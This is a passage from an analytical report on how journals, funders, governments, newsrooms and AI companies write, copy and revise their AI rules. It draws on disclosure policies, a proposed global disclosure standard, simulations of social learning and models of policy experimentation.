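The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* went the other way on 7 October. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026) strongly discourages authors from using AI to generate arguments, summarise other people's work or even make a paper more readable. The more an author uses AI for these purposes, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without review. Authors must declare all AI use immediately after the abstract and give the exact wording of their prompts for anything beyond simple uses such as translation.

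The editors cite no evidence that AI has harmed philosophy papers. They argue first that philosophy is conducted "by persons, for persons" and aims at understanding as well as at true statements. An AI that produced excellent arguments would not refute this. They also argue that a rule that is too strict is less risky than one that is too loose. Evidence could test this second claim, since strict rules also have drawbacks, particularly for authors who write in a second language. The editors acknowledge that philosophers have not reached a consensus, and they expect to change the policy when opinion settles. Thorp set the same condition at *Science*. If every editor waits for the community to decide, and the community looks at journals to see what is normal, opinion may settle on whatever the first few editors chose.

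PLOS, a non-profit publisher, also revised its AI policy in 2026. According to its *Research integrity and publication ethics*, PLOS gathered its rules for authors, editors and reviewers in one place, added answers to common questions and clarified what authors should disclose. PLOS says there that it made the changes because researchers need clear guidance. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) explained them to that journal's authors on 2 December. PLOS's earlier rules, in *Ethical Publishing Practice*, already required authors to explain how they had checked the AI's output and allowed PLOS to retract a paper for non-compliance.

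| Revision | Basis given | Data on compliance | Next review | Relation to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science*, November 2023 | Opinion among scientists | None | No date | Followed ICMJE, WAME and CSE |
| COPE, 2025 | Paper mills, more retractions | None on AI | No date | Consulted editors and publishers |
| ICMJE, January 2026 | AI use is everywhere | None, only a warning | No date, but updates every January | Refers editors to COPE |
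| Elsevier, August 2026 | AI is part of everyday work | None | No date | None stated |
| Springer Nature, September 2026 | Demand for guidance | None | "Periodically" | None stated |
| OUP, September 2026 | Survey of researchers | Survey answers, no count of disclosures | "Regularly" | Points to a planned joint standard |
| *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, October 2026 | Precaution, nature of philosophy | None | When opinion settles | None stated |
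| PLOS, 2026 | Researchers' need for clarity | None in its summary | No date in its summary | COPE member |

None of the eight set a date for checking whether its rule worked. EASE had strongly recommended in 2024 that journals monitor how well authors follow their AI policies and report on it regularly.

Several smaller revisions were more closely connected to results. JAMA's latest guidance spells out what authors may do with AI and what they must disclose, and RheumNow presents it as a response to very low disclosure rates and growing numbers of false references. Annette Flanagin, who co-wrote JAMA's first editorial on AI, also worked on the study that counted disclosures at its journals, so the people making the rule knew the figures. PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of preprints, also changed its policy after looking at how people used the site. Sansing (2026) explains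 in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that some reviews seemed to come from AI although the reviewers had not declared it, while other reviewers declared AI properly but published many reviews very quickly. A disclosure rule cannot catch the second problem, because those reviewers had obeyed it. PREreview did not say how many cases it found.

The *Journal of the Medical Library Association* predicted in its 2023 policy editorial that AI would become part of ordinary research work. In *AI, libraries, and literacy*, the journal's co-editor Michelle Kraft (2026) concludes that this "dramatically underestimated" AI's impact, and offers authors a framework for deciding whether to use AI at all.

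The publishers mostly reacted to a change in the technology and to confusion among authors, rather than to evidence about the effects of their own rules. This is a kind of learning, because an editor can see without compliance data that a rule written for a chatbot that polishes paragraphs may be wrong for an agent that runs an analysis. The revisions fit a common cause better than imitation, because they came close together but went in different directions. The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) is a mixed case. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) announced one revision in April, and AJPS (2026) announced another in August after months of discussion with Wiley, its publisher, and with editors of other journals.

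### A joint standard for disclosure

While publishers were revising their own rules, several umbrella bodies began work on a common standard. In early 2025 Bert Seghers, who heads a European network of research integrity offices, approached Kari Weaver, a Canadian librarian who had designed a disclosure framework, with a proposal for a global standard for disclosing AI use in research. The International Science Council, COPE, STM, the Global Young Academy and the foundation behind the World Conferences on Research Integrity took it up (World Data System, 2026). STM's *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* presents the project as a follow-up to STM's own classification of AI uses.

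*Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) describes the drafting group's plan for three rounds of public consultation. The first ended in February 2026 and the second ran from July to October. In the third, due by early 2027, the group will refine a draft called the Vancouver Standard, named after the city where the integrity conference met in May.

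*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as it stood in July. It covers every kind of AI tool and every research task that could affect the results, but only in peer-reviewed articles. Authors would have to disclose AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To decide, they would ask whether a reviewer or reader in their field would reasonably need to know about it. Many small uses could together require disclosure. Using AI for spelling, grammar or polishing generally would not. The drafters rejected a percentage threshold because nobody has a clear way to calculate how much of a paper's findings came from AI.

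Authors would sort what they disclose into 18 categories, from idea generation and study design to translation, twice as many as STM's classification has. The drafters left open whether these disclosures belong in the relevant parts of the paper or in a separate statement.

They also asked whether every paper should carry a statement on AI use, even if its authors used none. A paper without one is ambiguous because its authors may have used no AI, used it in ways they thought minor, decided to hide it, or never considered the question. A compulsory statement, like the declarations authors already make that they have no conflict of interest, would remove most of this ambiguity. An author who wanted to hide AI use would then have to write something false, which is harder than leaving something out.

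### Whether to have one standard now

Authors would gain the most from a single standard. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration of AI use, AJPS (in its April version) asked for the information in the text or footnotes and again in a questionnaire, and the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* asks for it after the abstract. An author who submits a paper to all three has to write the disclosure three times. OUP's 74 per cent is strong evidence that this confuses people. A common format would also let researchers count the same thing at every journal.

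Weaver and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which about a third of researchers said they had never disclosed their AI use when publishing. They hope a shared standard will help increase disclosure, but acknowledge that disclosure can make readers trust a paper less.

The main objection to a single standard is that nobody knows which form of disclosure works. The best clues come from differences between publishers, such as the much higher disclosure rate in Elsevier's engineering journals, and it would remove those differences before anyone had studied them properly. The consultation cannot fill this gap because its questions, such as where people stand between disclosing all AI use and disclosing none, measure what researchers would accept rather than what they would do.

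The threshold also leaves each author to judge whether their AI use was substantive. Many researchers who don't disclose AI use already say they judged it appropriate, so the threshold may change little for them.

One drawback of a separate statement, according to Weaver and colleagues, is that it risks "locking in a transitional structure" that may look obsolete once everyone uses AI. The 18 categories could also become outdated. They suit a researcher who hands over some tasks and keeps others, but if an AI agent plans and runs most of a study, the researchers would tick nearly every category and readers would learn little. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, argues that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes a short record, kept during the work, that others could check.

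Fields and editors also disagree. The drafters note that help with language may be substantive in philosophy and routine elsewhere, and the philosophers' October policy supports this. Within psychology, the Association for Psychological Science's *AI Revolution or Revulsion?* quotes one editor who wants authors to disclose every use. Another editor now requires authors to archive the AI outputs that shaped the work instead of reporting their prompts, and considers most journals' policies scientifically indefensible.

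The drafters could meet much of this objection by separating the 18 categories from the rules on placement and compulsory statements. They describe the categories as a shared vocabulary that works wherever the information appears, so journals could adopt the vocabulary now and go on differing over the rules until somebody has compared the results. A few publishers could also try the draft on a random half of their submissions before the final version. Without a trial, COPE and STM would be recommending an untested rule to thousands of journals, as COPE did in 2023. The drafters do intend a "living" standard with a process for updates, and, unlike in a cascade, a correction to a shared text would reach everybody at once.

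### Who revises fastest

Institutions differ a great deal in how soon they change an AI rule after making it.

| Institution | Rule | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | August 2025 | November 2025, then March 2026 | 3 and 4 months |
| AJPS | April 2026 | August 2026 | 4 months |
| ICMJE | May 2023 | January 2024, then January 2026 | 8 and 24 months |
| *Science* | January 2023 | November 2023 | 10 months |
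| DFG, on reviewers | September 2023 | December 2025 | 27 months |
| ARC, on reviewers | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 months |
| British funders | September 2023 | June 2026 | 33 months |

Open-source projects probably revise their policies even faster. In one study, maintainers had already revised about half of the policy files, although most of the files were less than nine months old. Funders were the slowest to revise theirs.

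Some institutions revise their rules less often partly because revision takes them more work. A maintainer can edit a text file in a minute. A funder has to treat everybody in a grant round alike, and its lawyers may need to rewrite the agreements its reviewers sign. The DFG had to secure the right to process proposals in AI systems before it could let reviewers use them. A large publisher has to inform editors at thousands of journals and change its submission forms. The European Commission's guidelines fit this explanation, since they are not binding and the Commission has revised them about every ten months.

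Revision also depends on how quickly anyone notices that a rule is failing. A maintainer who receives a useless AI-written change knows it that day and has to deal with it personally. An editor who receives a paper with undisclosed AI use usually never finds out. Funders have the same trouble detecting undisclosed AI use by reviewers, and a bad review mostly harms the applicant. This would explain why PREreview, whose staff can read its public reviews, revised its policy in response to what its users were doing, while most publishers revised theirs in response to what AI could do.

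The table makes Wikipedia look somewhat quicker than it was, because its editors argued from 2023 until August 2025 before they agreed on any general remedy. Volunteers who have to reach consensus can be slow to make a first rule and quick to tighten it once most of them have seen the same problem. Quick revision also burdens contributors, because peer review often takes many months. An author who submitted to AJPS in March 2026 could have faced two new policies before getting a decision. The philosophers' journal avoids this by generally applying its policy only to new submissions.

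## AI rules outside science: what copying saves and costs

Governments, newsrooms and AI companies have also written AI rules, and many of those rules are similar too. An institution that copies a rule avoids the work of finding one, but if every institution copies, none will find a better one. Researchers have studied this trade-off with simulations and experiments, most of them unrelated to AI policy.

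### Fast copying and early agreement

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman published a simulation of 100 people working on the same hard problem. A solution was a string of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on five of the others, so changing one could spoil several that had worked well. A person could easily reach a solution that no single change would improve, even though a much better one existed.

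In each round, people looked at the solutions of those they were connected to and copied the best one if it beat their own. If none did, they changed one choice at random and kept the change if it helped. When everyone could see everyone else, the group improved quickly and then stopped, because they all soon had the same solution. When people stood in a line and could see only their neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, and people further along the line kept improving different ones. This group did worse at first but ended with a better solution.

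*Impact of network structure on collective learning*, an experiment at a data science competition, found the same pattern in people. In one trial, members of the well-connected group settled on a few solutions within two rounds and hardly improved on them. After 15 rounds, every member of the poorly connected group had a better solution than anyone in the well-connected group.

Whether slow communication helps depends partly on whom people copy. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found that poorly connected groups did better when people copied the best performer, but well-connected groups did better when people copied the most common solution. Several people have to adopt a new idea before it becomes the most common one, so copying the most common solution preserves some variety. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid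 Groups* (2026), a review of this research, warns against recommending one network for every task.

Scholarly publishing is a well-connected network. A statement from COPE can reach thousands of journals within weeks, much faster than a solution could spread along the line of neighbours in the simulation. But unlike the simulated people, who could see whose solution was best, editors in 2023 could see only whose journal was prominent. They therefore risked losing variety without any assurance that the rule they copied was good.

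Close contact may still help editors pool facts. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, varied the connections in 16-person groups and found that people in dense clusters gathered more diverse information but proposed a narrower range of theories. If editors behave the same way, umbrella bodies should be better at collecting evidence about disclosure than at thinking of alternative rules.

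### When copying beats trial and error

Copying did much better in a computer tournament that Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) describe in *Why Copy Others?* They offered €10,000 for the program that survived best in a simulated world, and received 104 entries. The world had 100 possible behaviours, a few much more rewarding than the rest. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour at random and learn its exact payoff, copy another agent with some risk of error, or perform a behaviour it already knew. Only performing a behaviour earned a payoff. Payoffs changed over time, so knowledge went out of date. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which usually ran the same program.

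The winning program learned almost entirely by copying. When the organisers altered it to learn only by trial, it came last among the ten finalists. In direct contests against the original, the trial-only version could establish itself only when each payoff had a 50 per cent chance of changing in every round. This is evidence that copying can succeed even in a fast-changing field such as AI.

Copying worked because the other agents had already filtered the behaviours, each generally performing the best one it knew. The payoffs followed an exponential distribution. If the average payoff is 1, the best of five random behaviours has an average payoff of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. An agent that copies somebody who knows five behaviours can therefore expect more than twice the payoff of one that tries a behaviour at random, even if it cannot see any payoffs. When Rendell and colleagues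 changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit from this filtering, copying did badly.

Journals that copied the first disclosure rules adopted a reasoned guess, because COPE had not tested alternatives before choosing its rule. An open-source maintainer is in a much better position when copying a policy that another project has already revised after several bad submissions. Whether the copied institution had results to guide its choice therefore matters more than how fast AI is changing.

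Programs that did well in the tournament tended to earn less on average when everybody used them, because pure copiers relied on others to discover new behaviours. When everyone only copied, new behaviours came only from copying errors, and without errors the population could not keep its payoffs high. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) found in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* that populations that copied more knew more behaviours but performed fewer of them. The unused knowledge helped them respond when conditions changed. A journal's abandoned rules could help it in the same way, but only if its editors recorded what had happened under them.

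*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports a second tournament, with 51 entries, in which agents could spend time improving a behaviour they already knew. Improved behaviours brought greater rewards, but agents generally did not benefit from doing the improving themselves, and simple copiers did well once others had done it. Similarly, a journal that spends a year perfecting its disclosure form saves every journal that copies it most of that work.

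### Who pays for the experiment

The US Supreme Court judge Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Economists have since pointed out that other states may prefer to wait for the results. If a trial of a disclosure form took a journal 10 units of effort and was worth 4 units to each of 200 journals, it would be worth 800 units in total, but no journal would run it for its own benefit.

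*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) compares local and central decisions in a model with two regions. In each of two periods, a region uses either a familiar policy or a new one with uncertain results, and everyone sees the results. Local governments experiment too little because each ignores what its neighbour would learn. A central government takes that benefit into account but has to impose the same policy everywhere. It experiments more than local governments if the new policy is likely to work about equally well in both regions. Local governments may experiment more if there are several new policies to try, because each learns more by trying a different one from its neighbour.

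By this reasoning, a publisher or umbrella body should organise trials of rules that probably work the same way everywhere, such as the wording of a question on a submission form. Rules on AI images are better suited to local trials, since a mathematics journal would learn very little from a pathology journal's result.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) also lets governments choose which policy to test. In its model, two districts want somewhat different policies. Each picks a policy and decides whether to pay for an experiment, which succeeds with probability p. Each can then keep its own policy or switch to its neighbour's.

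If one district's experiment fails and the other's succeeds, the first will usually want to adopt its neighbour's policy, and it loses less by switching if that policy is close to its own preference. The districts should therefore test policies that are closer together than their preferences. Let p be each trial's chance of success. If the loss from an unsuitable policy grows with the square of its distance from a district's ideal, the best compromise is for each district to move towards the other by a fraction p(1 − p) of the gap between their ideals, provided the gap is not too large. Suppose a philosophy journal would like a disclosure form with two questions, a medical journal would like one with ten, and each trial has an even chance of success. Each journal should then move a quarter of the way, so the philosophy journal should test a form with four questions and the medical journal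 one with eight.

Callander and Harstad found that districts acting alone test policies that differ more than their preferences do, even though this leaves them somewhat worse off, so that a neighbour has less to gain by waiting for the results. Editors seem unlikely to make a form worse to deter imitators, but they may plausibly test whatever suits their own authors and software without considering whether anyone else could use the results.

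Their remedy is to let the districts experiment first and impose one policy afterwards. Each district then has a reason to experiment with a good policy that also suits its neighbour, since the central government may choose it for everyone. But some districts end up with a policy they like less than their own. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander gives the example of American health reform, in which the federal government adopted elements of a system that Massachusetts had already tried.

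The evidence that people leave experiments to others is mixed, according to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, though several laboratory studies found that people explored less in groups. ICML ran its randomised trial of two reviewer rules even though every other conference can use the results for free. Its organisers are researchers who could publish the trial as a paper, a reward that most editors of small journals would not get.

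### AI ethics guidelines and national strategies

AI ethics guidelines converged well before ChatGPT. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 of them from companies, governments and other organisations. They found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47, but no principle in all 84. The guidelines also differed on what the principles meant and how to carry them out. In 2023 Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues published a review of 200 guidelines, and transparency was again the most common principle, appearing in 165. Endorsing transparency is easy because it does not commit an organisation to revealing anything in particular.

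Governments' AI strategies follow the same pattern. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national strategies from 2017 to 2025 for their goals, methods and principles.

| Element | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
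| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies emphasise public consultation or legislation. Faveri and Bhasin call this divergence within convergence, because governments share broad language but not the measures to put it into practice. They warn that it may be "ethics washing". The low figure for national security shows a limit of counting documents, since some governments probably cover it in a separate defence strategy.

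Faveri and Bhasin's data cannot establish their claims that early movers such as Canada, China and Finland shaped later national AI strategies, or that convergence accelerated after 2020. They counted how many strategies contained each element in each year, but the number of strategies varied from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019, and they judged the yearly numbers too small for percentages. A government that publishes an AI strategy will also almost certainly want to support AI research, regardless of what Canada did. They acknowledge that the causes of the convergence remain underexplored.

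Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with those of three regional bodies. African strategies were the closest to their regional strategy, and the researchers suggest that governments with little AI expertise used the African Union's text as a template. That may be true of recent strategies, but the African Union adopted its text only in July 2024, so earlier national strategies cannot have copied it. The European comparison has the same problem, since the EU strategy dates from 2025 and only five of the 74 national strategies are that recent. Member states may have followed a 2018 EU plan, or the EU may have borrowed from its members.

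### Local rules and the EU AI Act

When organisations write their own AI rules, the differences can show legislators what a general law has missed. Kaffee and colleagues compared the AI policies of ten European news organisations and ten universities with the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The newsrooms' policies are broadly similar to the Act on human oversight and on telling people about AI-generated content.

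The newsrooms disagree about what AI may produce. The *Financial Times* and the Norwegian tabloid *VG* prohibit photorealistic AI images, while *Der Spiegel*, *Le Parisien* and the Dutch news agency ANP allow them. ANP and *Der Spiegel* also allow AI-written articles under human supervision, but the *Financial Times*, *Le Parisien* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* say that people write all their articles. A single European rule on either question would overrule some of these editors, and nobody has yet compared the results of the different policies.

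Some policies go further than the Act. The *Financial Times* keeps an internal register of AI use, which would let editors trace a mistake to a particular tool. *The Guardian* wants fair payment for people whose work trains AI models. Three newsrooms promise staff training. In 2025, Kaffee and colleagues read the Act as requiring training only at organisations that develop or deploy AI systems, which may exclude a newsroom that only uses a chatbot.

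Kaffee and colleagues suggest that legislators could learn from such policies. The policies can help legislators find gaps, but they don't show which remedies work. The sample also leaves out 17 of the 27 universities that the researchers checked, because they had no public guidelines.

### Safety frameworks at AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also write rules for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. For example, if tests showed that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

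The later frameworks share the structure of Anthropic's. In each, the company tests for a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, and promises particular safeguards if a model reaches it. The details differ more. OpenAI's first version, for instance, treated persuasion as a major category of risk, which Anthropic's did not.

The three frameworks have at least one common source. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, promoted this kind of policy in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. It had already tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2024 METR published a comparison of the frameworks, which it later extended to more companies. It found common elements such as capability thresholds, protection of the model against theft, and conditions for halting deployment. The comparison is a useful record of what the frameworks contain, but it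 is weak evidence that the companies agreed independently, since METR had helped to spread the idea.

Governments then encouraged other companies to follow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last ten days or so before the Paris summit. This timing fits government pressure much better than learning from other companies, although the promise was voluntary. In July 2025, less than two years after companies first tried the idea, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI made a safety framework part of one recognised way to comply with the AI Act. That September, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish one.

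In 2023 nobody had evidence that such a framework prevents disasters, and that evidence would be very hard to get because the disasters are rare. Companies can gather evidence on smaller questions, such as whether a test detects a capability or whether a safeguard prevents misuse. There is also some evidence that the frameworks affect what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them.

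By the end of 2025, Anthropic had revised its framework three times, Google DeepMind twice and OpenAI once. But frequent revision does not always mean that a company is learning. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer covered some sophisticated attackers inside the company. Outsiders cannot tell from the dates whether this change corrected an unrealistic requirement or made a requirement easier to meet just before it applied.

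Competition explains some of the revisions. In the April 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, largely because it thought a pause by one company would achieve little while others continued. These are much clearer cases of competition than any in publishing, where journals rarely mention their rivals when they change a rule.

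### What common rules save

A common rule spares people from learning several, which should help researchers like those in Oxford University Press's survey who were unsure what to disclose. An AI company that sells the same model in Europe and California also benefits if one safety framework satisfies the rules in both places.

Common rules also make it harder to seek out lax ones. OpenAI's provision about its rivals is good evidence that this matters to AI companies, since a company that expects to lose customers to a less careful competitor has a reason to become less careful too. The evidence for journals is much weaker. Authors could avoid journals with strict disclosure rules, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Elsevier's engineering journals ask for a separate declaration and still publish a large share of the field's papers.

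The third benefit goes to institutions that would otherwise have no rule. Wyoming's education department could publish advice for schools quickly because TeachAI had written a template. A small journal without a lawyer or an AI specialist can adopt COPE's statement and get a sound authorship rule for free. The 17 universities that Kaffee and colleagues found had no public guidelines might also be better off with a borrowed text than with none. This is the best argument for copying, and it is strongest where the reason for the rule is easy to check, as with the rule against listing chatbots as authors.

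### What common rules cost

Institutions that copy a rule also copy its mistakes. Strumpf repeats a well-known example, in which ten American states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors. A wrong assumption is harder to spot than a typing error. If journals all copy a rule that rests on one, such as that most authors will disclose AI use when asked, they will all have the same problem, and none will be testing a different rule that might work better.

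The largest drawback of copying may be the loss of comparisons between policies. Researchers could link Elsevier's separate declaration to more disclosure only because other publishers had handled it differently. ICML could measure the effect of a ban on AI reviewing only because it ran two rules side by side. If every journal had used the same form since 2023, a disclosure rate of 1 per cent would have seemed to reflect authors' behaviour, and nobody could have checked whether the form was responsible.

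A shared rule can also take longer to fix, because more people have to agree. The funders' record gives this argument little support, since the Australian Research Council revised its own rule no faster than the British funders revised their joint one. A central rule-maker can also be faster. Springer Nature, for example, can change the policy of thousands of journals in a day.

Shared rules therefore have the fewest drawbacks where local conditions are similar and someone has compared the alternatives. Most AI rules that institutions now share meet the first requirement better than the second.

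### Rules that are easier to improve

The simplest improvement is to record the reasons for a rule. Maintainers of open-source projects seldom explain their policy changes, and Faveri and Bhasin could not work out from 74 strategies why governments had agreed. A journal could publish a short note with each rule, giving the problem the rule addresses, the texts the editors consulted and what would change their minds. Editors in other fields could then see whether the reasons applied to theirs. California's law already requires AI companies to publish a justification when they materially change their safety frameworks.

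Institutions could also publish how many people follow their rules. Copying did well in Rendell and colleagues' tournament because the copied agents acted on results, and compliance figures would let journals do the same. In an information cascade, by contrast, later institutions see only earlier decisions. JAMA and the BMJ Group have published their disclosure rates, even though the figures were embarrassing. If the other large publishers did so in a common format, an editor could copy the disclosure form with the best results instead of the one from the best-known journal.

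Review dates would help because evidence gets old. The winning program in the tournament gave less weight to information as it aged, using a formula that also works as a rough guide for rules. If a rule had value w when an institution adopted it, the average rule has value v, and conditions change with probability c each month, its expected value after i months is

w(1 − c)^i + v(1 − (1 − c)^i)

Suppose a rule is worth 10 when new, the average rule is worth 4, and each month there is a 5 per cent chance that a change in AI makes the old evidence worthless, which reduces the rule's expected value to the average. After a year the rule's expected value is 7.2. After 33 months, the time the British funders took, it is 5.1, little better than a rule chosen at random. The 5 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows why a rule on AI agents needs an earlier review than the rule against listing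 chatbots as authors, because the reasons for that rule hardly depend on the technology. The EU's code of practice requires companies to assess their safety frameworks at least once a year. None of the eight revisions of journal and umbrella-body policies described earlier set a date for checking whether the rule worked.

The most useful step would be to vary rules on purpose. Wiseman and Owen point out in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that fear of risk and the temptation to wait for others discourage American states from experimenting, despite their reputation as laboratories. They rank experiments by rigour, including how well each controls for other influences on the result. By that standard, ICML's random assignment of reviewers is a strong experiment, while the accidental differences between publishers' forms are weak ones because publishers also differ in their fields and authors.

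An umbrella body such as COPE could ask several publishers to run randomised tests of disclosure forms, and announce in advance that the common standard will follow the form that works best. This is close to Callander and Harstad's remedy. Publishers would have a reason to take part, since the one whose form was chosen would not have to rebuild its submission system. The organisers would have to decide beforehand how to judge which form works best, because a form that produces more disclosures does not always produce more informative ones.

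Deliberate variation suits some rules much better than others. A journal can safely show half its authors a different form, but no responsible regulator would let half the AI companies drop their safeguards against biological weapons as an experiment. Companies could still vary how they test for dangerous capabilities by giving the same model to several independent teams with different methods and comparing their findings.
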